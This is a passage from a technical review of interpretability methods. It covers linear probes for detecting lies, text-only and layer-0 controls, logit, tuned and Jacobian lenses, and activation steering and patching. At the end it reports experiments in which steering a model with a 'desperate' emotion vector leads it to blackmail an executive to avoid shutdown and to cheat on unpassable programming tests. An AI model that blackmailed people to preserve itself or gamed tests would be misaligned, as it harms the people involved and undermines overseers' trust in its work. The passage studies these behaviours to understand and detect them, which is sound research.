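Anyone with a linear probe can run a simpler version of the denial test by changing the context and keeping the reply the same. Bajwa and Poesio's paired-persona plot (October 2026) does this with "honest" and "deceptive" in the system prompt. They also tested their probes on 27 scenarios with identical replies. In one, a salesperson tells a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton, and the prompt determines whether that is true. Four of their five probes scored above 0.95, far higher than any of them scored on role-played lies, where the replies differ.

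Identical replies rule out wording in the reply, but not everything in the prompt. In the T-shirt example, the deceptive prompt also offers the salesperson a reward for a sale, so a probe might detect the incentive. The invented pair below changes only one fact, whether the speaker of "I never saw it" was "at the window" or "in the cellar" when a car went past. The procedure is:

1. Choose two contexts with the same number of tokens, so that every word of the reply keeps its position.
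2. Put the same reply after both and score it with the same probes.
3. Convert the scores to z-scores using the same neutral text.
4. Subtract the true version from the lie, cell by cell.

Each cell below shows the lie's z-score, the true version's z-score and the difference. A cell is red if the difference is 2 or more, orange if it is at least 0.5 but less than 2, and white otherwise.

| | I | never | saw | it |
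|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 0.5 − 0.4 = ⬜ 0.1 | 3.0 − 2.8 = ⬜ 0.2 | 4.0 − 1.5 = 🟥 2.5 | 3.5 − 0.9 = 🟥 2.6 |
| Layer 2 | 0.2 − 0.3 = ⬜ −0.1 | 3.2 − 3.1 = ⬜ 0.1 | 2.5 − 1.6 = 🟧 0.9 | 1.5 − 1.2 = ⬜ 0.3 |
| Layer 1 | 0.0 − 0.0 = ⬜ 0.0 | 3.0 − 3.0 = ⬜ 0.0 | 1.0 − 0.9 = ⬜ 0.1 | 0.2 − 0.2 = ⬜ 0.0 |

In an ordinary heatmap of the lie, "never" would be bright at every layer. It almost vanishes from the difference plot because the probe scores it about as high when the denial is true. The remaining difference is at "saw" and "it" in layer 3.

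The remaining difference could still come from the word "window". To check, one can add the reply "I clearly saw it", which is true at the window and a lie in the cellar. These are the z-scores for "saw" at layer 3:

| Reply | At the window | In the cellar |
|---|---|---|
| "I never saw it" | 4.0 (lie) | 1.5 (true) |
| "I clearly saw it" | 1.1 (true) | 3.2 (lie) |

The two lies score 3.6 on average and the two true statements 1.3, a difference of 2.3. The window raises the score by only 0.2 on average, and "never" raises it by 0.6. If the probe had only added a score for the window to a score for "never", the lies and the true statements would have had the same average.

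The result from one set of four texts could be due to chance, so the comparison needs repeating with other stories. If the lie effect averaged 2.1 over 20 sets with a standard deviation of 1.5, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.4 to 2.8. Even then, the probe might be detecting statements that contradict the prompt rather than lies. Adding a speaker who was at the window but has lost their memory would help separate the two, because their "I never saw it" would be false but sincere.

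### Changing the words

Replies with matched wording test whether the probe responds to anything beyond the words. A second control keeps the concept but changes the words, for instance by rewriting "I swear I never touched the money" as "The money was there when I left". If both are lies but only the version with "swear" and "never" is bright on the heatmap, the probe depends on phrasing. A third set of texts uses the suspicious words without a lie, such as a true denial or a dictionary entry for "fraud".

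Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) applied such controls to probes that separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on prompts from the training datasets. The researchers then had a language model replace the harmful part of each harmful prompt and keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When the rewrite also changed the phrasing, the probes recognised 83% to 100% as harmless. They also flagged as harmful 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program).

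The probes also missed most of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a collection they had not seen in training, detecting at most 30.5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that such probes learn phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness. The experiments support this for these probes, but the training data made it likely, because the harmless examples came from separate datasets with their own style. The probes therefore never needed to tell a harmful request from a harmless one with the same phrasing.

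### Holding out a subject, and its format

Testing a probe on new subjects shows whether it has learned the vocabulary of the old ones. *Rift* (2026) fitted a probe to honest and false answers about geography, and the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But *Rift* used only 12 facts per subject and acknowledges that the lies in all three subjects shared a template, which the probe may have learned instead. A stricter test would also change how the lies come about between training and testing, for instance by training on instructed lies and testing on lies told for money. The results on trading reports and sandbagging are therefore more informative than results on a new list of facts would be.

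### A classifier that sees only the text

The control that takes the least compute uses no activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) counts the words in each prompt, gives less weight to words that occur in most prompts (a method called TF-IDF), and fits a logistic regression to the weighted counts. This classifier differs from an ordinary logistic-regression probe only in its input. The paper also tries pairs of neighbouring words, short sequences of characters and prompt length, then keeps the best as its baseline. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds a probe on the average of the tokens' starting vectors (their embeddings). *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest such baseline.

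How much probes outperform word counts varies a lot between concepts. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), word counts detected sycophantic replies with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97, which is 0.01 to 0.08 below the probes. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports a wider gap for sentiment, 0.83 from words and 0.97 from activations, and attributes it to phrases like "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that its probe clearly beat word counts on new datasets.

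Lenses need the same comparison. In a forum comment under a review of Anthropic's workspace paper, a user described a pre-registered test of the paper's new lens on a model trained to follow hints without admitting it. The lens scored 0.746 on held-out data and word counts scored 0.690, so the lens did not beat word counts by the margin set in advance. On control texts with no hidden behaviour, the lens scored 0.591, which the commenter called chance, although the reported interval of 0.532 to 0.659 lies above 0.5. This is one informal result, but it suggests that a readout can look insightful and still add little to reading the transcript.

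The baseline should be given all the text that the activations could depend on. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares probes with a classifier that reads only the prompt. The probes do modestly better than the classifier before the model reasons and much better afterwards, which the paper takes as a sign that the decision forms during the reasoning. But the later activations also reflect the written reasoning, which may state the decision outright, so a fairer baseline would read the reasoning too.

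If a text-only classifier is as accurate as the probe, that doesn't prove the probe relies on words, since two classifiers can be equally accurate for different reasons. A text-only classifier is still useful for checking a particular heatmap, because it has a weight for every word, and one can print those weights as a coloured strip under the plot. If the heatmap and the strip are both bright at "never", that column should be tested with a matched pair before anyone interprets it as a lie.

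## Testing claims about the layer or token where a concept appears

In the difference plot for "I never saw it", the lie first stood out clearly at "saw" in layer 3, but the model may recognise it in an earlier layer. "Saw" already had a difference of 0.9 in layer 2, so a lower cutoff would have moved the start of the lie to that layer. The layer 2 probe may also be worse than the layer 3 probe, since researchers fit the two separately. If it separates lies from true statements only 70% of the time, its dark cells are weak evidence that layer 2 lacks information about the lie. Authors can help readers judge this by printing each probe's accuracy on new texts beside its row.

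### Layer order and token order

In a heatmap with layers running upward and tokens running left to right, information moves up a column, or up and to the right when attention copies it to a later token. So the cell for layer l and token t can influence the cell for layer l′ and token t′ only if l′ > l and t′ ≥ t.

A bright cell at layer 20 over the third token and a bright cell at layer 5 over the ninth token can't explain each other. The exception is text that the model wrote itself, because the activations at the third token affect which word comes fourth, and the model then processes that word from the bottom layer up. An onset claim should name both a layer and a token, because "the lie appears at layer 5" may be true at one token but not the next.

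In some plots, the vertical axis doesn't follow the order of processing. The attention heads of one layer work in parallel, so in a plot with one row per head, the lowest bright row isn't the earliest. The same goes for rows sorted by accuracy. In models that handle images, the layer axis can span several networks. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, fitted probes to every layer of several small models, from an image network through a small connecting network to a language model. The image passes through all three, but the words of the question enter only at the language model, so a probe for something in the question would have nothing to detect before that point.

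### The layer 0 check

The easiest way to test a claim about where a concept first appears is to fit a probe to the tokens' starting vectors, before any layer has run (usually called layer 0). Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, shows why this test matters with two probes on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model with 26 layers.

Leung's first probe classified adjectives in fixed sentence templates as positive or negative. Leung used 144 prompts for training and 48 for testing, and no sentiment word appeared in both sets. The probe was 100% accurate from layer 0 through most of the network and 96% to 98% accurate in the deepest layers. It could classify new words because similar words have similar starting vectors. "Glorious" is close to "wonderful", so a probe trained on one can classify the other. The result shows that the probe works, but not where the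 model computes sentiment, because this task doesn't require the model to compute anything.

Leung also refitted the probe to shuffled labels, and the gap between real and shuffled accuracy peaked at 0.73. Since real accuracy can't exceed 1, the shuffled probe scored at most 0.27 at that peak, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. This can happen when the shuffled labels are negatively correlated with the real ones by chance. The low score suggests that one shuffle is a noisy control and that averaging over many would be better.

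For the second probe, Leung chose a label that depends on two words together. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" count as positive, and "terrible" and "not wonderful" as negative. These are the test accuracies on 64 prompts:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 50 | 59 | 64 | 56 | 73 | 88 | 97 | 98 | 100 |

No probe can read this label by adding up separate words. Suppose it gives "wonderful" the score g, "terrible" the score b, "not" the score n and the rest of the sentence the score c. To classify every case correctly it needs:

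- g + c > 0 for "wonderful"
- b + n + c > 0 for "not terrible"
- b + c < 0 for "terrible"
- g + n + c < 0 for "not wonderful"

Adding the first two lines gives g + b + n + 2c > 0. Adding the last two gives g + b + n + 2c < 0, which contradicts it. At layer 0 the probe can only add up a score for each word, because the starting vectors contain no context and Leung averaged the activations over the whole prompt. Something in the first eight layers must therefore combine the adjective with the negation.

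Adding a layer 0 row to a heatmap takes almost no computation. The word "never" starts with the same vector in every text, so it gets the same layer 0 score whether or not the speaker is lying. If a column is already bright in that row, its brightness can't show where the model first represents the statement as false.

### What the rise does not show

The table also shows how much the onset layer depends on the accuracy cutoff. The concept appears at layer 2 with a 60% cutoff, layer 5 with 75%, layer 6 with 95% and layer 8 with 100%. The 60% cutoff is hard to defend because, with 64 test prompts, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at layer 2 runs from about 52% to 76%, and accuracy falls again at layer 3.

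The 75% cutoff is better justified because a rule that only adds up words can get three of the four cases right, which would make it 75% accurate if the cases are equally common. Layer 5 is the first layer where the probe clearly beats every such rule.

Even then, the information was already present at layer 0. The averaged starting vector reflects both the adjective and the "not", and a small neural network used as a probe could in principle combine them and so detect the concept at layer 0. That probe would arguably be doing the combining itself, which is a good reason to prefer a linear probe. But the claim then has to be that the concept becomes linearly readable by layer 5, not that it was absent before.

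Theodoridis and colleagues likewise note that, in their driving models, "not encoded" means only "not linearly encoded". They compared simulated street scenes that differed in only one detail. An object's presence could be read from the middle layers of the image network onwards. None of the models had a separate direction for the object's orientation, although in some cases the image network preserved it implicitly in the spatial layout of its activations.

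Leung notes that the curve doesn't show which attention heads or other components combine the words. It also can't show whether the two classes keep moving apart after layer 8, because accuracy can't rise above 100%. Leung recommends looking at the whole region where the concept becomes readable instead of naming one best layer. Averaging over the prompt also hides which token carries the combined meaning, which a heatmap would show. A random-weight baseline would be useful here too.

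### Dating a concept by its largest jump

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, avoid choosing a cutoff by defining a concept's "belief point" as the layer where the average probe score of texts with the concept increases most over the previous layer. They use it to find where toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness appear in two small models.

The definition uses raw dot products, so it has the same problem with scale as a heatmap of raw scores. Suppose a probe vector of length 1 has these cosine similarities with the average toxic text:

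| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Length of activation | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Raw score | 0 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |

The cosine jumps at layer 2 and then stays constant, but the raw score rises most at layer 5, so the definition would place the concept's appearance three layers too late. The definition also leaves out texts without the concept. If the scores of harmless texts rose just as much between two layers, the rise would still count as the concept appearing, even though the probe had become no better at distinguishing these texts from ones with the concept.

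Results from the same paper suggest that something similar happens with toxicity. Its belief point in Gemma-2-2B is layer 22, late in the network. But Palit and colleagues found that two features in the first layer did most to predict how confidently the probe classifies each prompt. One responds to insults about people's intelligence or sanity, and the other to strong swear words and slurs. Much of what the probe detects is therefore available from the words by the first layer. Layer 22 is where the score grows fastest, which need not be where the concept first appears.

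The same rule wouldn't work for accuracy either. In Leung's table, the largest jump is from 56% to 73% at layer 4, still below what a rule that only adds up words could achieve. A curve can also fall and recover, so its steepest step may mark a recovery. The reasoning scores in Gemma-2-2B, for example, dropped below their starting level between layers 6 and 14 before recovering. Measuring the gap between the two classes in standard deviations would fix the problems with scale and harmless texts, but the steepest step could still be a recovery.

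### When a concept appears along the text

Token order is hard to test because a probe may keep finding a concept long after the model has finished using it. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) studied this in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using logic puzzles such as "((True and False) or (True xor True))". Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, an open model, solved 256 larger puzzles with 31 steps each, writing out every step in a fixed format. Every answer contained the same markers, such as the colon after "Result", so the researchers could line up all the answers at the same stage.

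At each marker, they measured how cleanly the activations separated puzzles where a given step came out true from those where it came out false. They used manifold capacity, defined as 2/N*, where N* is roughly the number of random dimensions one must keep for the two groups to remain linearly separable, so capacity is high when a few dimensions are enough. Unlike probe accuracy, it doesn't require training a classifier.

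At layer 20, the capacity for a step rose sharply just before the model wrote that step's answer, then fell back. It rose again, though less, when a later step required the answer. Probe accuracy stayed high long after the first peak, so a heatmap row for this step would stay bright through text where the model was working on something else.

This is partly because attention can copy the answer to any later token once it is written down. Only the cells before the written answer can show that the model had worked it out in advance, so Chun and colleagues took their "Result" reading at the last token before it. They found the same pulse in two other models, and in a task where the model checked applicants against eligibility rules. They think the model lowers the separation between steps to make room for the next computation, and the timing fits this but doesn't establish it.

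Aligning texts by event would also improve many heatmaps of lies. An author could align 200 replies at the first false word and average the scores at each of the ten tokens before it. A rise in those averages is much better evidence of planning than a bright cell in one reply.

### Three lenses

A probe needs labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance. A lens instead translates an activation into the vocabulary words it favours, which lets us look for concepts that nobody thought to label. All three common lenses use the model's own last step. The model rescales its final activation and multiplies it by a table W_U, which holds one vector for every item in the vocabulary. This gives every item a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The lenses differ in what they do to an earlier activation h before this step:

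- Logit lens (2020): softmax(W_U · norm(h))
- Tuned lens (2023): softmax(W_U · norm(A_l h + b_l))
- Jacobian lens (2026): softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h))

The logit lens does not alter the model's computation. It assumes that a middle layer represents words along the same directions as the last layer, an assumption that holds fairly well late in the network and poorly early on.

The tuned lens has a matrix A_l and an offset b_l for each layer. Researchers fit both so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

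Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens at Anthropic in July 2026. A Jacobian is a table of how much each entry of one vector changes when we nudge each entry of another. Here it is

J_l = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

where the average covers 1,000 short texts, every token t and every token t′ from t onwards. Because t′ can come later, the lens picks up words that the model might say further on as well as the next word. The averaging removes effects that occur only in one particular context.

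The three lenses can give different onsets for the same text. One prompt asked indirectly for the colour of Mars, so the model had to identify the planet first. Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, as a percentage of the network's depth.

| Lens | Middle layers | Upper layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | Fragments such as "vah" below layer 58 | "Mars", then "red" |
| Tuned | "red" from layer 38 | "red" |
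| Jacobian | "color" | "Mars", then "red" |

With the tuned lens, the answer appears to be present at layer 38, before the model has identified the planet. This happens because researchers fit the lens to predict the model's final output. If activations that suggest a question about colours often lead to the answer "red", the lens's best prediction is "red", even when the model hasn't computed the answer yet. The Jacobian lens measures which outputs would become more likely if the activation changed very slightly, so it is less likely to show answers that later layers have yet to compute.

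In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's readouts mostly reflect its offset, b_l. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing b_l made the readouts in those layers almost identical to the logit lens's. The offset is the same for every text, so a word that appears because of it can't be evidence about the text being examined.

The Jacobian lens also shows little in the first third of the layers. The researchers leave open whether the model has no such concepts ready yet or an average Jacobian is a poor guide so far from the last layer. However, an experiment that doesn't use a lens suggests that something changes in the model at this depth. In sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a blend of two countries' starting vectors. In early layers, the activation shifted smoothly from one country to the other as they changed the blend.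 From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This shows where the model settles on one country, although information about both was present from layer 0.

### Evidence of real timing

The same study has the strongest evidence so far that some onsets follow the order of a model's computation. Claude Opus 4.5 received the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and correctly answered 49. Solving this step by step gives 21, then 42, then 49. In the Jacobian lens, 21 reached the top of the ranking around layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers.

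This is more convincing than most onset claims because the arithmetic determines in advance the order in which the results should appear. A second method gave the same order. The researchers averaged activations over prompts where the first result was not 21, subtracted the average for prompts where it was 21, and added the difference to the activation at one layer at a time. This changed the answer only around layer 71. For 42 it worked around layer 79, and for 49 in the last few layers.

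The separation is less sharp lower in the ranking. All three numbers start climbing together after the first third of the network, so with a loose cutoff they would seem to appear at the same time. The study also shows only 25 evenly spaced layers, which can make a gradual change look abrupt.

Swapping concepts gives further evidence about the order. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's "spider" and "ant" components and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

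Swapping the animal took effect earlier than swapping the number, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the "spider" direction simply contained some "eight", both swaps should work at the same depth. A result from the arithmetic prompt points the same way. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, while replacing 21 with 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely. The same number led to different answers because different steps remained.

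In one prompt, the model had last chosen option A, learned that the outcome made it happy or sad, and had to decide whether to repeat or switch. At the final full stop, the lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping the components for these words between the two versions reversed the model's choice in both. A bright full stop in a heatmap may therefore hold a summary of the preceding text, which is another reason not to delete all punctuation.

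A planned word can also show up several tokens before the model writes it. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." With "light" swapped in, the line ended in "morning light" instead. The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so the planned ending must have influenced the words leading up to it.

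These swaps are better at showing that a concept matters than at showing where it matters. In the spider experiment, for example, the researchers changed every token position at once, so the result can't show that the model stored "spider" at any particular token.

Dark cells are as ambiguous with a lens as with a probe. Claude continued a passage with lines of about 46 characters and broke the new lines at roughly the right column, but the lens showed no numbers at any token of the prompt. When the researchers asked how long the line was, the lens showed numbers at 20 tokens. The model must have had some information about length in both cases, but that information took the form of a word only when the question was asked.

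### An outside review and a failed replication

Anthropic asked an outside interpretability researcher to write a public review of the study. The reviewer found the swaps and the arithmetic results especially persuasive, and saw no good alternative explanation for the plan stored at the full stop. The agreement between the lens and the averaged activations mattered to this judgement because it rules out many ways the lens alone could mislead.

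The reviewer still expects the lens to miss concepts that have no single-token name, and to produce noisy directions and some false positives because averaging Jacobians over ordinary text is a crude method. The noise probably matters more for interventions than for reading, because adding or removing a slightly wrong direction also disturbs other things in the activation. The reviewer therefore recommends the lens for generating hypotheses and is more doubtful about using it to confirm them.

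The reviewer and two colleagues also reproduced many of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. But in some of the prompts they examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the 17% gap in Claude may not hold for every model or prompt.

A forum post by a self-described beginner reports a less successful attempt on GPT-2. It compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens by checking how highly each ranked the model's top prediction for the next word. Over 60 prompts, the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, the post reports that the Jacobian lens did better at one of 23 layers, but the ranks it gives for that layer, 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens, would mean the Jacobian lens did slightly worse.

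This is weak evidence about the Claude results. Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens worst of the three at predicting the next word through most of the network, and they don't consider that a defect, since they built it to show intermediate steps. None of the prompts tested in the post had known intermediate steps. Its models are also tiny by current standards, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. In a second test, the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the words one to five tokens ahead. That result is harder to dismiss because the task is closer to the lens's purpose, and refitting the lens on 150 texts instead of 30 didn't help.

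The post's most useful lesson is that a lens can score well without using any information from the text. When its author kept only the largest 1% of the weights in J_l, the Jacobian lens appeared to improve, scoring best at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts it ranked only nine different tokens first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining weights belonged mainly to dimensions with massive activations. Because commas are common, a lens that always predicts them will often rank the right token highly.

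Plotting only the rank of "red" at each layer can suggest a false onset, because the plot doesn't show whether the words ranked around it are meaningless. It helps to print the top ten tokens for a few layers on either side of the apparent onset, and to check how often "red" ranks equally high at those layers in unrelated texts. If it is in the top ten for a third of those texts, finding it there in a question about Mars is weak evidence that the model has reached the answer.

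## Intervening where the heatmap is bright

A probe can pass all the earlier checks and still read information that the model never uses. To find out whether the model uses a highlighted direction, one has to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

### Three kinds of change

Adding, usually called steering, pushes the activation along a direction v, such as the probe's weights. The number α sets the strength and the sign:

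h′ = h + αv

Projecting out removes the part of the activation that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v

Patching uses the activation h_A from the same layer and token of a matched text. One can copy all of it, so that h′ = h_A, or only the part along v:

h′ = h + ((h_A · v − h · v) / ‖v‖²) v

After any of these changes, the model computes the remaining layers and the later tokens as usual.

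In the toy heatmap from the beginning, the layer 2 cell over "saw" had activation (3, 3), probe w = (2, 1) and offset −6. Suppose that v = w and that the same cell has activation (1, 3) when the statement is true.

| Change | New activation | New probe score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3) | +3 |
| Add v once | (5, 4) | +8 |
| Project out v | (−0.6, 1.2) | −6 |
| Patch along v | (1.4, 2.2) | −1 |
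| Patch the whole cell | (1, 3) | −1 |

The training examples scored between −3 and +3, and adding the probe direction or projecting it out pushes the activation's score outside that range. Projecting out sets w · h to zero, which isn't a neutral value for this probe. Setting w · h to its average on neutral text changes the activation less, and patching keeps the score within the range of real scores.

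Adding v shows that the direction can influence the output. But it can't show that the model was using what the heatmap shows at a particular cell, because adding v can have the same effect on a dim cell as on a bright one. Projecting v out and patching come closer to showing this, because they change only what is already there. Zou and colleagues also recommend a recovery test, which removes the concept completely, puts back only that direction and measures how much of the behaviour returns.

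### What to compare the effect with

Any large enough change to an activation will alter the output, so when an intervention adds the probe's direction, the first control is to add a random vector of the same length. When the intervention instead projects out the probe's direction, projecting out a random direction is too easy a test, because in 4,096 dimensions the activation's component along a random direction is typically only about 1/64 of the activation's length. If the component along the probe's direction is a tenth of that length, removing it changes the activation more than six times as much. A fairer control subtracts a random vector as long as the component that the projection removed. Directions from probes trained on shuffled labels are again a stricter control.

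The second comparison is with patches to dim cells. If patching the dim cell at "I" changes the output as much as patching the bright cell at "saw", the bright cell has no special effect on the output. The texts should also include pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the colour of the car, to show how much any patch disturbs the model.

The third is other layers, with the strength scaled to each layer. A vector of length 10 is as long as the activation in an early layer where activations have length 10, but only 5% as long in a layer where they have length 200. Zou and colleagues point out that when you steer several layers at once, changes in early layers carry forward. If later layers don't change the vector, adding it at 20 successive layers puts 20 copies of it in the running sum.

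It also helps to try several intervention strengths and to check an unrelated ability, such as arithmetic, because an intervention can stop a model from lying merely by leaving it unable to write coherent sentences.

### A heatmap of effects

Patching every cell in turn gives a second heatmap, coloured by effect. It needs an outcome that comes after the cells, because changing "saw" can't change the word "never" before it. With "I never saw it", one could ask the model afterwards whether the statement was true and record y, the log-odds of "yes" over "no". The effect of patching the true version into the lie at one cell is then

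e(l, t) = (y_patched − y_lie) / (y_true − y_lie)

An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that patching one cell had as much effect as swapping the whole text. Suppose y is −1 after the lie and 3 after the true version. If patching "saw" at layer 2 raises y from −1 to 0.8, the effect is 1.8/4 = 0.45. In this invented grid, red marks effects of 0.4 or more, orange marks those from 0.1 up to 0.4, and white marks anything less.

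| | I | never | saw | it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | ⬜ 0 | ⬜ 0 | ⬜ 0 | ⬜ 0 |
| Layer 2 | ⬜ 0 | ⬜ 0.02 | 🟥 0.45 | 🟧 0.10 |
| Layer 1 | ⬜ 0 | ⬜ 0.01 | ⬜ 0.05 | ⬜ 0.02 |

The difference plot for this pair was brightest at "saw" and "it" in layer 3, where the effect is exactly zero. It has to be zero because a three-layer model has no attention layer left to carry the information to later tokens, so the layer 3 activation affects only the choice of the next word. A comparison of the two heatmaps should leave out layer 3. In the other rows, the heatmaps agree fairly well for this pair, with "saw" at layer 2 highest in both.

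The rank correlation between probe differences and effects within each row, averaged over many text pairs, measures the agreement. Some agreement will come from position alone, for instance if later tokens always matter more. Comparing each pair's probe heatmap with the effect heatmap of an unrelated pair shows how much. A full grid of 32 layers by 40 tokens takes 1,280 patched runs per pair, so researchers may prefer to patch blocks of neighbouring cells.

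A bright cell without an effect may hold information the model doesn't use, or the model may have another copy elsewhere. A dark cell with an effect may hold the concept in a form that the probe misses, but a whole-cell patch also carries over everything else that differs between the texts. Patching only along the probe's direction can separate the direction's effect from the rest. If that gives 0.40 of the 0.45 effect at "saw", the direction accounts for most of it. If it gives 0.03, the model is using something else in the cell.

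### The most accurate probe in the utility experiment

The best direction for reading a concept may be a poor one for changing it. In the utility experiment mentioned earlier, Zou and colleagues compared five ways of finding a direction, using pairs of short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other. The five were logistic regression, "Love" minus "Hate", the difference of class means, principal component analysis, and clustering the activations into two groups.

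They tested each direction in three ways. First, they measured its accuracy on new scenarios. Second, they cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and had the model write 40 more tokens, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A separate sentiment model then judged whether the continuation with the direction added was more positive. Third, they projected the direction out and measured how much accuracy fell.

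Logistic regression was the most accurate but barely steered the model. "Love" minus "Hate" failed only the removal test. The difference of means did best overall across the three tests, and principal component analysis and clustering also did well in all three.

An example shows how an excellent probe can fail to steer. Suppose the first number in an activation is s + n, where s is utility and n is noise, and the second number is 0.1n. A probe with weights (1, −10) reads utility perfectly, because s + n − n = s. But its direction lies almost entirely along the second number, which contains no utility, so adding a vector of length 1 in that direction raises the first number by only about 0.1. The difference of class means points along (1, 0). It reads utility less accurately, but adding it at the same length raises the first number by 1. It is uncertain whether this explains the result for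 logistic regression, but it is a good reason to steer with the difference of means even if the heatmap uses another probe.

A direction that does steer a model may account for only part of a behaviour. Zou and colleagues added fixed vectors for truthfulness to LLaMA-2-Chat and tested it on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 34.1% for the 7B model and from 35.9% to 42.4% for the 13B model. They also computed a new vector for each question by subtracting the activations under an instruction to be untruthful from those under an instruction to be truthful, which raised accuracy to 47.9% for the 7B model and 54.0% for the 13B model. A fixed vector pushes every text in the same direction, which evidently isn't the best direction for all of them.

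### The emotion study

The April 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues is one of the fullest attempts to connect probe readings with behaviour. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the training texts itself, with 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token on, since the emotion should be apparent by then, and subtracted the average over all emotions.

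The resulting vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To clean them, the researchers ran neutral transcripts through the model, found the principal components that explained half of the variance, and projected these out of every vector. This reduced token-to-token fluctuations but didn't change the main findings.

To test whether the vectors merely respond to emotional words, the researchers varied a single number in a prompt, such as the dose in the earlier Tylenol example, where the user feels great and asks for help getting more. The early layers showed no systematic difference at the digit. In the later layers, the "terrified" score was higher for the dangerous dose, most clearly at the colon just before the model's reply. The user's cheerful tone can't explain that difference, but a probe for medical danger would presumably show it too, so the test is weaker evidence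 that the vector tracks fear specifically.

To measure preferences, the researchers then wrote a list of 64 activities, offered the model all 4,032 ordered pairs, and compared the scores it gave to the answers "A" and "B". From these choices they computed an Elo rating for each activity, as in chess. The ratings were 2,465 for being trusted with something important to someone, 1,374 for formatting data into tables, and 583 for helping to defraud elderly people.

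Separately, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and read the emotion probes on the words describing it. The "blissful" score correlated with the ratings at 0.71 and the "hostile" score at −0.74. A heatmap could also suggest such correlations, but they don't show that the model uses the directions when it chooses.

For the steering test, the researchers split the activities into two halves. They added an emotion vector, scaled to 0.5 times the typical length of an activation in those layers, to the tokens of one half and left the other half unchanged. "Blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, an activity that the model had chosen half the time against some alternative would be chosen about 77% of the time after gaining 212 points and 15% after losing 303.

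They repeated this with 35 vectors. The more positively an emotion's probe score correlated with the original ratings, the more steering with its vector tended to raise the model's preference (r = 0.85). This is stronger evidence than the two examples. All 35 vectors had the same strength, so if steering had only disturbed the model, there would be no reason for the vectors that best predicted a preference to raise it most.

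But the 35 vectors are not 35 independent tests. The main axis of variation among them runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and positions on it correlate at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. A single pleasantness direction that influences choices could by itself produce much of the 0.85, so the experiment is better evidence that pleasantness influences choices than that bliss in particular does. Adding the "blissful" vector to the words of an activity may also make the activity itself seem more pleasant.

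Pleasantness doesn't explain the later experiments. In one scenario, the model learns that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. With "desperate" added at a strength of 0.05, a tenth of the strength used in the preference test, the model blackmailed the executive in 72% of runs. With "desperate" subtracted or "calm" added, it never did. But adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Adding "angry" increased it up to a strength of about 0.025 and then reduced it, apparently because stronger anger disrupted the model's planning. At 0.1, the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage.

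On seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, increasing the strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. Increasing "calm" lowered it from about 65% to about 10%.

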